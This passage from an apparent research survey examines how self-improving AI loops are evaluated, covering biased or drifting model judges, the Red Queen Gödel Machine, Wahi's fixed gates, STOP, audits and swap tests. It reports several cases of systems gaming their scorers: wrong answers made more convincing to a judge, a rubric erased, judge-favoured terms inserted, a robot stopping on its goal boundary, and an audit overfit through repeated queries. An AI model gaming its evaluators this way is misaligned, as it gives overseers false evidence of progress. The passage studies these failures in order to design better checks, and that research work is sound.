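Clade-based scores also give no credit for help between lineages. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search rules but sometimes lets an agent study how an agent from another lineage handled the same task. This system raised an agent built on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from 50.8% to 93.3% on Polyglot. When an agent improves this way, the new version joins only that agent's clade, so the agent that provided the example gets no credit, even if the improvement would have been impossible without it. Having different improvers modify the same starting version and comparing the results would measure the ability to improve more directly.

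## Judges that contradict themselves or change during a run

If a judge prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, a greedy gate, which accepts any candidate the judge prefers to the current one, can replace A with B, B with C, and C with A again. Neither keeping an archive nor pooling scores over a candidate's descendants helps when the judge contradicts itself.

### Circular preferences

A judge can have cyclic preferences without being careless. Suppose it compares two versions at a time and favours the one that wins on more of three criteria. The versions rank, from best to worst, C, B, A on correctness, B, A, C on clarity, and A, C, B on brevity. B then beats A on correctness and clarity, C beats B on correctness and brevity, and A beats C on clarity and brevity. A panel of three judges, each with one of these consistent rankings, would produce the same cycle by majority vote.

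Chance can also create a cycle. If the versions have a clear order but the judge gets each comparison wrong with probability e, three comparisons form a cycle with probability e(1 − e), which is 16% if e is 0.2. Asking the judge five times about each pair and taking the majority verdict lowers the probability of a cycle to 5.5%, and asking 25 times lowers it to 0.04%.

Repetition, however, makes a cycle that comes from the judge's criteria more likely to appear. If 70% of the judge's verdicts on each pair follow the cycle, three single verdicts, one for each pair, all follow it 34% of the time. Taking the majority of 25 verdicts on each pair raises that figure to 95%.

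*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) had a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters judge each answer several times, and kept only verdicts that enough of the repeats agreed on. Requiring more agreement made the verdicts more accurate. This method filters out answers that the model judges inconsistently, but not errors that it makes every time.

Tournament ratings remove cycles because they give each version a single number. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise results into ratings, assumes that a version rated r beats one rated s with probability 1/(1 + e^(s − r)). A gate that compares ratings from the same tournament therefore never records a net gain for returning to an old version.

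The ratings depend on which versions take part. Suppose B beats A 90% of the time, C beats B 60% of the time, and A beats C 60% of the time. If each version plays each of the others equally often, B comes first and A last. If the loop has also produced four near-copies of C, A comes first and B last, even though no verdict on any pair has changed. A self-improvement loop is likely to produce such near-copies because most candidates are small edits of an earlier version.

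### Order, wording and authorship

Chen and colleagues list position, length and authorship among the known biases of model judges. Suppose a judge picks whichever of two equally good answers comes first 60% of the time, and the test program always puts the candidate's answer first. A candidate that improves nothing then wins 60% of single comparisons and 85% of majority votes over 25 comparisons.

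Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts brings a useless candidate's win rate back to 50%. A stricter gate could require a win in both orders, which a useless candidate would achieve 24% of the time if the two verdicts were independent. Swapping the order does not remove circular preferences or a preference for long answers.

The wording of a judge's instructions can change its verdicts. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had several models judge 1,920 programs. Judges from the Llama and Mistral families rejected too many programs under a strict prompt and accepted far too many of the same programs under a lenient one.

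A judge's preference for its own model's writing matters in a self-improving system because the judge often runs on the same model as the agent it scores. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) examined a reviewer and several paper-writing agents that all used GPT-5.5. The reviewer accepted 45% of 100 human-written papers but 64% to 86% of the agents' papers. This looks like self-preference, but no human expert graded the agents' papers, so more of them may have deserved acceptance.

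Even if the incumbent and the candidate start with the same advantage, a loop can raise its score by making its text more like what the reviewer's model would write.

### When the scorer learns too

In self-rewarding training, which Weizhe Yuan and colleagues described in 2024, one language model writes several answers to a question and also scores them. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Since the same weights do both jobs, each update to the writer also changes the judge.

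Suppose the judge accepts 60% of the answers in round 1 and 74% in round 2. To find out how much of the rise is due to the judge, the designers can save both versions of the model and let each one judge both sets of answers:

| | Round 1 judge | Round 2 judge |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 answers | 60% | 70% |
| Round 2 answers | 63% | 74% |

The acceptance rate rose by 14 points, but the new answers lead by only 3 or 4 points when either judge scores both sets. The remaining 10 or 11 points come from the change to a more lenient judge. A greedy gate with a stored score of 60 would therefore accept candidates that are no better than the incumbent. If the judge had become stricter instead, the gate would reject real improvements.

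A judge can also improve during a run. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* reports that the Gemma model judged answers more accurately after one round of training on its own verdicts. The loop's own scores aren't enough to identify such an improvement, because they can rise whether the judge becomes more accurate or more lenient.

### Zhou's self-play experiment

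Keeping the original judge fixed stops the scoring scale from changing, but it does not ensure that a higher score means better answers, as Zhou's main experiment shows. In each of two training rounds, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics problems. It judged them without seeing the correct solutions, and training favoured answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. A hidden check, not used in training, compared the final answers with the correct ones.

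The judge accepted 72% of answers to 1,319 other problems before training and 94% after it, while the share of answers that were correct went from 21% to 20%. The judge accepted about 96% of correct answers throughout, but the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%.

The wrong answers became more convincing during training, so a more lenient judge can't be the whole explanation. When Zhou froze the original judge and gave it the later answers to a smaller set of problems, it accepted 89% of the wrong ones, compared with 65% before training. The later wrong answers were shorter on average than the earlier ones and tidy in form, but their arithmetic was wrong. In a control experiment that rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy hardly changed.

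The new errors also fooled judges that had no part in the training. A Llama judge accepted 57% of wrong answers, up from 48%, and a Gemma judge accepted 92%, up from 76%. Zhou then required the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all to agree. Even in the run where this panel did best, it accepted 55% of wrong answers, up from 44%. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the training reward, its acceptance of wrong answers rose more, from 41% to 73%.

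The size of the problem depends on how often the model is wrong. The difference between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy equals

(share of answers that are wrong) × (share of those accepted) − (share that are correct) × (share of those rejected)

The difference between the pass rate and accuracy can never exceed the share of wrong answers. Zhou deliberately kept that share near 80% by not letting the model write out its reasoning. With written reasoning, accuracy was about 84% and the difference was only 9 points. Even at low accuracy, the drift doesn't always occur. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, the pass rate rose without any gain in accuracy in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

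### Making the judge answer first

A judge instructed to recompute the solution independently still accepted 72% of wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing it with the candidate's. Acceptance of wrong answers fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the candidate's answer from the start.

Zhou explains the difference with a bound. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% here. The rate of 72% shows that the judge was copying from the answer under review when it was supposed to be recomputing it independently.

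For the training reward, Zhou also used a stricter form of this procedure in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the candidate's answer. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The procedure kept the score meaningful, but the model's accuracy stayed about the same.

The experiment gave this method favourable conditions. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 93% of the problems as a judge but only about 20% as a writer, because as a writer it couldn't write out its reasoning. In a loop working at the limit of its model's ability, the judge doesn't have this advantage over the writer. On harder programming problems, Zhou let judges pick the best of 16 programs and measured how far their verdicts overstated the share that passed hidden tests. Answering first reduced the overstatement from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased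 it from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

Iacob and colleagues let the judge change, but only at set times and under an outside test. They named their system after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. It uses the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search, but each version contains an evaluator as well as the agent that does the task. For paper writing, it works as follows:

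1. *Freeze.* One reviewer scores all the writers until the next checkpoint, and nothing may change it during that phase.
2. *Test the challengers.* Meanwhile, the search tests the reviewers in other versions on trusted examples, in this case papers with known human decisions.
3. *Replace.* At the checkpoint, the system compares cautious estimates of the reviewers' accuracy, using the 5th percentile of each one's plausible success rates. The reviewer with the highest estimate takes over, and the current one stays if there is a tie.
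4. *Erase.* After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer. It keeps the results on trusted examples and re-scores old versions only when the search returns to them.

The intervals between checkpoints double in length, which limits the amount of re-scoring. Even if every checkpoint required re-scoring all the results so far, a run with 12,288 evaluations would need fewer than 24,576 re-scorings. With a checkpoint every 100 evaluations, it would need about 750,000.

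In a test with a smaller language model, Iacob and colleagues removed parts of this procedure. With a fixed reviewer, the writer eventually got all 75 of its papers accepted, so the score no longer separated better writers from worse ones. When the system replaced reviewers but kept the old scores, its ranking of versions hardly changed, and the system stopped replacing reviewers.

If the accuracy estimates are exact, every replacement improves performance on the trusted examples. With finite samples, the winner's curse applies again. If a reviewer judges 80% of papers correctly, its accuracy measured on 100 papers has a standard error of 4 percentage points, so the best of 50 equally good reviewers would appear about 9 points better than it is. The cautious estimate doesn't correct this if all the reviewers are tested on the same number of papers, because it lowers every estimate by a similar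 amount.

Another limit, which Chen and colleagues point out, is that a writer's score from one phase still can't be compared with a score from another, because the trusted examples put all the reviewers on a common scale but not the papers they grade. Iacob and colleagues therefore picked the best writer in each phase and had a fixed panel score the results afterwards.

### Results for papers and proofs

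The panel for paper writing consisted of four model reviewers, and each writer produced 100 papers. The baseline used the same kind of search with a fixed reviewer. Each column shows the percentage of papers accepted:

| Reviewer | Baseline writer | Red Queen writer, similar search cost | Best Red Queen writer, about five times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted reviewer from Sakana AI | 1 | 2 | 5 |
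| Reviewer from the Hyperagents study | 12 | 43 | 40 |
| Reviewer from the baseline search | 64 | 81 | 86 |
| Red Queen reviewer | 10 | 29 | 31 |
| Average | 21.8 | 38.8 | 40.5 |

The Red Queen writers beat the baseline with every reviewer, and without the system's own reviewer the best writer still leads the baseline by 43.7% to 25.7%. But the result depends more on the reviewer than on the writer. One reviewer accepted 5% of the same 100 papers, and another accepted 86%. All four reviewers also ran on the same language model as the writers, so they may share preferences that human readers don't have.

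For proof writing, three model graders marked solutions to 20 Olympiad problems from 0 to 7. Iacob and colleagues also included a proof-writing procedure that people had designed:

| Prover | Average mark, all graders | Average without the Red Queen grader | Full marks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed by people | 4.07 | 4.08 | 55.0 |
| Baseline search | 3.73 | 3.60 | 45.0 |
| Best Red Queen prover | 4.33 | 4.03 | 48.3 |

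The Red Queen prover beats the human-designed procedure only under the system's own grader, which gave full marks to 60% of the prover's solutions. The other two graders gave full marks to 40% and 45% of them. All three gave full marks to 55% of the human-designed procedure's solutions. With only 20 problems, the average marks have standard errors of about 0.4, so the prover's lead over the baseline is also uncertain.

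The graders themselves could be tested more reliably, because humans had marked 548 other solutions. In a separate experiment, the full Red Queen method produced a grader that matched the human mark exactly 67.3% of the time, compared with 65.7% for a grader from a search that never replaced its scorer. The 95% intervals for both extend about 10 points either way, so these results don't establish that replacing the scorer produces better graders.

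Iacob and colleagues also tried to correct the apparent self-preference. After replacing a reviewer, the system collected the agents' papers that the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and 29% to 31% of the agents' papers. Its accuracy on human papers was 80%, compared with 84% for the reviewer it replaced. Equal acceptance rates are a reasonable target only if the two groups of papers are equally good, which nobody checked. The reward also treats every collected paper as wrongly accepted, even if some deserved acceptance.

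In programming, tests show which code changes work, so researchers can check directly whether a judge's success on trusted examples carries over to the search. Before the final replacement, the six code reviewers that Iacob and colleagues analysed accepted 82% to 100% of the changes that failed the tests, although each had been chosen for its performance on trusted examples. The last reviewer accepted only 21% of the failing changes, but also only 35% of the passing ones.

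### Six attempts to improve a judge

Wahi (2026) argues in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* that no model judge, even an improved one, should make the final decision. Wahi bases this argument on several months of running loops that rewrote prompts for contract review, compliance checks and code-quality ratings.

In an early prototype, a model rewrote the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. It replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder, and the judge's replies no longer contained ratings. The test program silently filled in a 3 each time. The gate selected the ruined prompt because the 3s had a lower average error against the human ratings (0.92) than the original judge's ratings (0.96).

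Wahi later tried to bring a judge closer to reference ratings of 54 code directories. The table shows how often the judge gave exactly the reference rating:

| Round | Change to the judge's instructions | Exact matches out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions to reduce leniency | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | A limit on ratings for code with memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
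| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | A limit for a related fault in user interfaces | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the rating | 28 | 0.57 |

Only the last change, which has the model write its reasons before its rating, brought a clear gain. Adding more advice to the rubric had no comparable effect. When the rating comes first, the model writes reasons to justify a number it has already given. The change controls the order in which the model writes, as does Zhou's rule that the judge must answer first.

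The evidence for this gain is limited, because the gain is three directories over round 1 in a single run. Engineers rated only 15 of the 54 directories. A model adjusted to match their ratings rated the other 39, so for most of the test the table measures agreement between two models.

### Checks that the judge cannot overrule

Wahi's alternative keeps a model judge as an adviser and adds fixed checks around it. Each proposed prompt change passes through three gates:

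1. A program counts the edits and added examples, searches for instructions to use forbidden tools, and checks that the output format is unchanged. A rejection here is final.
2. A model called the Teacher judges whether the change is clear and likely to work on new cases. It can reject a change but can't overrule the program.
3. The system applies the change and runs the evaluation again. It restores the old prompt if the pass rate has fallen.

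This order also saves tokens (units of text). In one run on 100 cases, diagnosing faults, writing the change and judging it took about 15,000 tokens, while the evaluation took about 45 million.

Wahi counts 13 rejections and reversals over roughly 50 rounds. In six of them, the Teacher had approved a change that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The count also includes the placeholder incident, although Wahi writes elsewhere that the gate promoted that prompt and only a human audit caught it. The count therefore doesn't measure how many bad changes the finished system would stop.

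The last gate depends on an accurate evaluation, and in the two contract suites with free-form answers, a model still judges whether each answer passes. In another case, a loop added terms that a judge favoured to every explanation, and the pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0% although the agent found no more defects. The gate would keep such a change. It also accepts ties and lucky gains, which are more likely because most of Wahi's suites have fewer than 20 cases.

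### Where each approach is feasible

Evaluation can rely mostly on fixed checks when a program can test the result, as with code that must pass hidden tests. For other results, fixed checks can still catch broken formats, forbidden instructions and missing ratings with little effort. They can't determine whether an essay is insightful or a contract clause is wise.

The Red Queen method suits tasks, such as writing papers and proofs, where outputs can't be tested directly but people have already graded many similar examples. It needs enough examples to tell good evaluators from bad ones, and they have to resemble what the loop will produce later. Its search also requires far more resources than a few mechanical checks. The two approaches are compatible, since Iacob and colleagues already keep the code that runs the tests and records the scores outside the system's reach.

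Both approaches fail if the trusted labels are wrong. In one of Wahi's loops, a data error had marked an agreement as compliant even though it lacked the required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, the judge counted this as a mistake, and the loop removed the tax rules from the agent's instructions. A Red Queen system with the same labels would have favoured reviewers that overlooked the missing clauses.

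## Suites of checkable tasks and independent audits

One of Wahi's loops deleted correct tax rules because of a single wrong label. A loop depends less on such labels if the result of each task can be checked automatically. Wang suggested scoring each program entirely by its performance on program-design tasks of this kind.

### A score made of design tasks

The exact score in Wang's model is impractical because scoring one program means working through many others. A task suite avoids this. With a suite of 50 tasks, scoring 100 candidates takes 5,000 task runs, no matter how many programs are possible.

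The choice of design tasks also matters, because the loop depends on versions that write good successors. Writing a program to a specification is closer to that skill than translating a letter is. Wang also mentions a more rigorous alternative, in which a program reasons about its own future behaviour, including its later rewrites, but he calls this an open and challenging problem.

### Scoring an improver by the programs it improves

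Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, built a system close to Wang's suggestion. It leaves the language model unchanged and improves only the program that calls it:

1. An improver I takes a score function u, a solution s and a language model L, and returns a new solution, I(u, s, L).
2. The seed improver, which people wrote, asks the model for several better versions of the solution and returns the one with the highest score.
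3. To score an improver, the system lets it work on the starting solutions to a set of tasks and averages the scores of the results. Zelikman and colleagues call this average the meta-utility.
4. An improver is itself a program, and the meta-utility is a score function. The system can therefore give the improver its own code to improve, and repeat this with the result.

The main experiment used a puzzle called learning parity with noise. Each 10-bit string has a label that depends on whether a hidden subset of its bits contains an odd or even number of ones, and some labels are wrong. A solution must learn from labelled strings to predict the labels of new ones. With GPT-4 as the language model, average accuracy on new instances rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement.

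Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better improvers, after four rounds, and tried it on five tasks that had played no part in its development:

| Task | Starting solution (%) | After the seed improver (%) | After the improved improver (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance | 43.9 | 44.3 | 56.7 |
| Modified quadratic assignment | 20.4 | 20.6 | 22.1 |
| 3-SAT (satisfying logical formulas) | 0 | 21.2 | 75.1 |
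| Maxcut (dividing a network in two) | 0 | 58.7 | 74.2 |
| Parity without noise | 50.0 | 59.3 | 81.7 |

The improved improver did better on all five tasks, so it had learned more than a trick that works on only one. However, the table covers a single improver, which was chosen for its good results, and all five tasks are small algorithmic problems that a program can score immediately.

With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, average performance fell over the rounds, and only 12% of the GPT-3.5 runs improved by at least 3%. An improver can pass the task suite and still damage its own code. For example, GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed replacing text at random, with a low probability for each line. Short task solutions often survived this, but the improver's longer code did not. If each line has a 2% chance of damage, a 10-line solution stays intact 82% of the time, but a 60-line improver only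 30% of the time.

The score function also didn't check the shape of the list of predictions. It counted the predictions that matched the true labels and divided by the number of labels. One solution returned its predictions in an unexpected arrangement and got an "accuracy" of more than 1,000%. Such a mismatch can make a program compare every prediction with every label. With 100 of each, it makes 10,000 comparisons, about 5,000 of which match by chance, and dividing by 100 gives 5,000%. An accuracy above 100% is obviously an error, but a flaw that raised a score from 61% to 66% would have been much harder to notice.

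The method also needs a fast score function. If an improver tries ten solutions to each of five tasks, scoring that improver takes 50 evaluations, and choosing the best of ten new improvers takes 500. That is about eight minutes at one second per evaluation, but 500 days if each evaluation requires a day of laboratory work.

### Which goals have an automatic evaluator

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, applies the same idea to problems in science and engineering. It normally improves its users' programs, not its own. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), the user supplies a description of the problem in words, a simple first program, and an evaluation function that AlphaEvolve cannot modify. The system then keeps a population of programs, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). A language model writes variations on them, and evaluators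 with a fixed time budget score the results.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists applications of AlphaEvolve to data-centre scheduling, circuit design, matrix multiplication and the efficiency of language-model training. More efficient training could in turn benefit AlphaEvolve, which runs on language models. All four applications suit automatic evaluation. For example, a program can confirm that a new way of multiplying matrices always gives the right product, and count the multiplications it needs. Formal proofs are an even clearer case, because a proof checker accepts or rejects each one by fixed rules.

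Many goals have no such evaluator. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* lists complex biology, clinical medicine, ecosystems and social science as fields that often lack a cheap, clear, low-noise evaluator. A new treatment's effect on survival may take years to appear, and a government can introduce a pension reform only once under the same conditions. Designers can use a simulator or a model judge instead, but the loop will then exploit the differences between that substitute and the goal.

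### Checkable does not mean correct

A test can return the same result every time and still be wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of 500 software faults on which the Huxley-Gödel Machine ran its larger search. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. The rate among the other 362 may be much lower, since OpenAI picked the suspicious cases. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI later judged about 30% of the tasks in another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, to be broken.

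When a gate compares two versions, flawed tests cancel out if both versions fail them, but they do harm if only one version can pass them. Suppose that 82 of the 500 tests reject every correct repair except the original one. The incumbent repairs 80% of all faults correctly and has memorized none of the original repairs. The candidate repairs only 75% correctly but has memorized the original repairs for half of the flawed tasks. The incumbent then scores 66.9% and the candidate 70.9%, so a greedy gate accepts the candidate even though it repairs fewer faults correctly.

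Tests also pass some solutions that they should reject. Reed (2026) says in *The Goodhart Singularity* that the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. Maintainers also care about style and readability, so some of the rejected solutions may well fix the bug. But if the designers want code that a project can use, all the rejected solutions count as false passes.

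Checkable tasks therefore still need an audit. Chen and colleagues require two kinds of independence. The audit must use tasks that nobody has used to choose checkpoints (saved versions of a model), training settings or anything else. It also needs a grader whose systematic errors differ from those of the development judge, the scorer that guides the loop. New software tasks whose tests are badly written in the same way would meet only the first requirement.

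### When the audit shares the judge's bias

Chen and colleagues calculate how much an audit overstates progress when its grader shares part of the development judge's bias. As before, a version's development score is its true score u plus the judge's bias b plus noise. Its audit score is

u + λb + noise

The number λ is the fraction of the bias that the audit shares. It is 1 if the same judge grades the audit in the same way, and 0 if the audit grader's errors are unrelated to the judge's.

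To find the audited gain, subtract the initial version's audit score from the final one's. If the audit's noise averages zero for every version the loop might select, it drops out on average, which leaves

expected audited gain = true gain + λ × (final bias − initial bias)

Bias that was there from the start cancels, so only the bias that the loop has added matters. Suppose that the true score rises from 50 to 53 while the judge's bias rises from 2 to 12. The development score goes up by 13 points, and the audit gives these results:

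| Shared fraction of the bias (λ) | Audited gain (points) | Overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 7 | 4 |
| 1 | 13 | 10 |

Adding tasks reduces the noise but leaves the overstatement unchanged. If each accepted change adds at least half a point of bias and none removes any, an audit with a λ of 0.4 will overstate the gain by at least 4 points after 20 changes.

A judge from another company does not guarantee a low λ. In Zhou's self-play experiment, the Llama judge accepted wrong answers 9 points more often and the Gemma judge 16 points more often, compared with about 25 for the training judge. That makes λ very roughly 0.4 for Llama and 0.6 for Gemma.

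Designers can estimate λ only with a third grader whose errors are unrelated to the bias, such as a test program, a panel of experts or a fixed set of labelled examples. In the example above, such a grader would measure a gain of 3 points. Since the other two graders measured gains of 7 and 13, λ = (7 − 3)/(13 − 3) = 0.4. The third grader may be too expensive to use in every audit, but designers could use a sample of its grades to correct the cheaper one. They would need to update the correction, because the loop may find new errors that the first two graders share to a different degree.

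### Gains that shrink outside the loop

Of the 114 studies that Chen and colleagues examined, 24 include experiments of their own in which gains in development carried over only partly, or not at all, to an audit. This proportion is not a failure rate, because most studies do not report the paired scores that would reveal a difference, and in six of the 24 the difference concerns a comparison method or a rejected candidate. In 11 cases, the development score and the audit gave conflicting results for the same systems; for example, one rose while the other stayed flat or fell. In five, the audit found a smaller gain or the gain did not carry over to a different field. In seven, audited gains reversed in later rounds or did not recur in other runs, and in one the audit itself was compromised.

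In the most extreme case, a robot-control loop accepted a change only after it had passed replays, trials in new scenes and a held-out task, yet the robot never succeeded at its target task in 123 rounds. The evaluator used a spherical boundary to judge whether the robot had reached its goal, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface.

Gains on the tasks that guide an agent's search sometimes carry over to other benchmarks, though they are smaller there. The Mendel Gödel Machine improved by about 42 points on the 60 Polyglot tasks that guided its search, and the same agent gained 10.0 points on SWE-bench Pro and 13.3 on a multilingual version of SWE-bench. In the same study, the agent produced by the Huxley-Gödel Machine's method lost 3.4 points on SWE-bench Pro. These benchmarks differ in difficulty, so the numbers do not give an exact rate of transfer.

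Gains can also fade as a loop continues. ECG-RSI, a system for reading heart recordings, cut its error rate on the feedback data from 39.6% to 21.3% in three rounds. On seven outside benchmarks, it gained 13.1 points in the first round, 3.0 in the second and 0.4 in the third, when its results on three of the seven got worse. A single audit at the end would have shown a large total gain but not the slowdown.

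### The swap test

An audit of the final system can establish that the system is better, but not that the improver is, because the two change together. Chen and colleagues give an example with two systems that both score zero. Any improver raises the first system's score by 0.1 and the second's by 0.8. If a run applies its early improver to the first system and its late improver to the second, the late one looks far better, although the two are equally good. An improver can also look worse while it is getting better, because its gains may shrink as the system nears its maximum score.

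Chen and colleagues prove that if each state of the system always occurs with the same improver, the results are equally compatible with an improver that makes no difference. More runs of the same kind would therefore not settle whether the improver makes a difference.

Their remedy is the swap test:

1. Make two identical copies of one starting system.
2. Let an earlier improver work on one copy and a later improver on the other, with the same budget.
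3. Audit the systems they produce, and repeat the comparison to measure the influence of chance.

The two starting systems must be identical except for the improver, because systems with equal scores may differ in how easy they are to improve. In one such test, MetaRSI's developers found that the original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2. A study of the AIDE² system compared an improver discovered by the system's loop with one designed by people. The final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, and the researchers called the result inconclusive.

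The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison with a fixed improver tests whether a whole run goes better when the improver is allowed to change, but the two runs soon work on different versions of the agent. The swap test isolates the improver's effect, but only for the chosen starting system. An improver adapted to recent versions might do badly on an early one, so a general claim requires an average over several starting systems. Showing that the improver is getting better at an increasing rate requires a series of swap tests.

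### How often researchers run these checks

Chen and colleagues recorded which of these checks the 114 studies report. The table covers the 90 that call their own loop or system recursively self-improving:

| Check | Studies to which it applies | Studies that report it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation on tasks unused for any selection | All 90 | 54 (60%) |
| Audits at several points in a run | 45 that claim accumulating gains | 27 (60%) |
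| Comparison with another method on an equal budget | All 90 | 33 (37%) |
| Audits of at least two complete runs | All 90 | 20 (22%) |
| Swap test on an equal budget | 26 that claim a better improver | 4 (15%) |

Audits of repeated runs are probably rare because each run can be expensive. In 66 of the 90 studies, the researchers ran the loop only once or did not state how often they ran it, so many published gains may come from one lucky run. Swap tests are scarce more because of how studies are designed than because of expense. Of the 26 studies that claim a better improver, 23 report a comparison involving it, but most of these compare whole runs or different methods. The Self-Taught Optimizer is one of the four exceptions, because it tested improvers from different rounds on the same tasks and starting solutions.

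To check the AI assistant's classifications, a person independently classified a random sample of 30 studies. The two disagreed on 177 of 900 entries, and a third reader, who didn't know which entries came from the assistant, agreed with the person on 174. In the corrected sample, 45% of the self-described recursive systems used tasks that were not used for selection, and 14% had audits of repeated runs, so the 60% in the table is probably too high. The sample's percentages are imprecise because it contains only 22 such systems. The count of swap tests is more reliable because a person classified all the improver comparisons separately.

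The survey also covers only papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant. Chen and colleagues looked at 20 well-known works as well, most of which that search didn't cover, and found a similar pattern. Only 25% audited repeated runs, and the Self-Taught Optimizer was the only one with a matched swap test.

### A sealed audit

In *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) use an audit to steer the loop, although an audit usually means a check that doesn't influence the loop's choices. They prove a limit on how far a score from such an audit can exceed real progress.

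In each round, the system earns a reward equal to the fall in its prediction loss on a fixed audit. Loss measures how badly a model predicts, so lower is better. If the loss goes from 2.0 to 1.6, then to 1.9 and 1.5, the rewards are 0.4, −0.3 and 0.4. Their sum is 0.5, the difference between the first loss and the last. The values in between cancel, so the system can't keep collecting reward without a net fall in its audit loss.

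This is exact if the reward uses the average loss over all possible audit examples. A real audit has a finite number of examples, n. Suppose its measured loss is within Δ of the true loss for every version the loop can reach. The initial version may look worse than it is by Δ, and the final one better by Δ, so

total measured gain ≤ true gain + 2Δ

The number of rounds does not appear in this limit. If the loop can reach N versions and the loss lies between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

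Δ ≤ R × √(ln(2N/δ)/(2n))

With a million reachable versions, 10,000 examples and a δ of 5%, the measured gain can exceed the true gain by at most 5.9% of the full range of the loss. As in Wang, Dorchen and Jin's rule, N must include every version the loop could have reached, not just the ones it tried.

The proof needs several assumptions, and Mittal and Gupta tested what happens without them:

- *Losses must count as well as gains.* A system that earns reward for every improvement but pays nothing for getting worse can forget and relearn the same thing forever. In their experiment, such a system collected 1.42 units of reward while its real change was −0.07.
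- *The audit must stay fixed, outside the system's control.* When the system was scored on data from its own training stream, it appeared to make about 40 times as much progress as it did on the audit.
- *The system must not be able to memorise the audit.* When they trained a model directly on an audit of 24 examples, its measured loss fell by 2.39 while its loss on new examples rose by 1.50.

A loop can break the first of these rules just by the way it totals its gains. Suppose it retests the incumbent on 100 new tasks each round, and every candidate is only as good as the incumbent. It accepts about half of them, and near a 50% success rate, the accepted ones lead by an average of 5.6 points. A designer who added up those leads would report a gain of about 280 points after 100 rounds. A separate audit of the first and last versions would show, on average, no difference.

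Hiding the audit examples is not enough if the system can see many scores. In another experiment, an attacker made 8,000 queries to an audit with 200 examples and saw only the scores. Its measured gain exceeded its gain on new examples by 3.24, above the calculated limit of 1.64. The theorem still holds, but the attacker could build models whose measured loss was much further from the true loss. The gap stayed below the limit when the audit rounded its scores, used the Ladder or released only one score. The attack also failed against audits of 3,200 examples or more.

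The audit reward had a modest practical benefit. Mittal and Gupta let a system choose what to practise from 24 kinds of solvable grid puzzle and 8 kinds that were pure noise. With the audit reward, the system reached an accuracy of 38.7% and spent 22% of its practice on noise, compared with 37.6% and 25% when it practised all kinds equally. A system rewarded for making prediction errors did worse, reaching 33.8% and spending half its practice on noise.

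Mittal and Gupta stress that the limit does not show that the audit covers everything the designers care about. A sealed audit with the same bias as the judge would still certify a false gain.

### Can an isolated loop improve only on its own tests?

Some researchers expect that AI systems able to do AI research will soon produce superintelligence, meaning systems far better than people at almost everything, even if they rarely leave the data centre. Reed argues that such systems would mainly get better at their own tests. His argument has four steps:

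1. AI systems become good at the tasks they can practise.
2. For most tasks outside programming, AI companies have descriptions and advice but no record of people actually doing the work. Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples.
3. Simulation can't fill the gap, because the system would need to know already what success looks like. Some of the information doesn't even exist until customers, voters or opponents react to what the system does.
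4. Systems therefore have to acquire most skills through use in the real world, which is slow and expensive.

Reed gives the example of a model trying to find out whether its latest algorithm would make its successor better at becoming president. The model can only use a test of this ability, and nobody knows how well the test predicts elections. Reed also doubts that isolated researchers could instead invent a way of learning quickly after release, because they would need a varied set of real problems to tell a good learning method from a bad one.

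Reed describes part of his argument as a guess and does not claim that superintelligence is impossible. He also makes an exception for programming, where an AI company is its own customer and sees whether the code works.

One reply is that skill at improving may carry over to new fields, as in the Hyperagents experiment with Olympiad mathematics. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* reports a gain of 0.630 in 50 rounds there, while agents from the original Darwin Gödel Machine achieved none. The advantage was no longer statistically significant when the improvements ran over several stages. Chen and colleagues add that the experiment transferred both the agent that does the tasks and the one that makes the changes, so it isn't a clean swap test. The experiment also doesn't answer Reed's main point, because the new field had its own score, as did all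 five of the Self-Taught Optimizer's new tasks.

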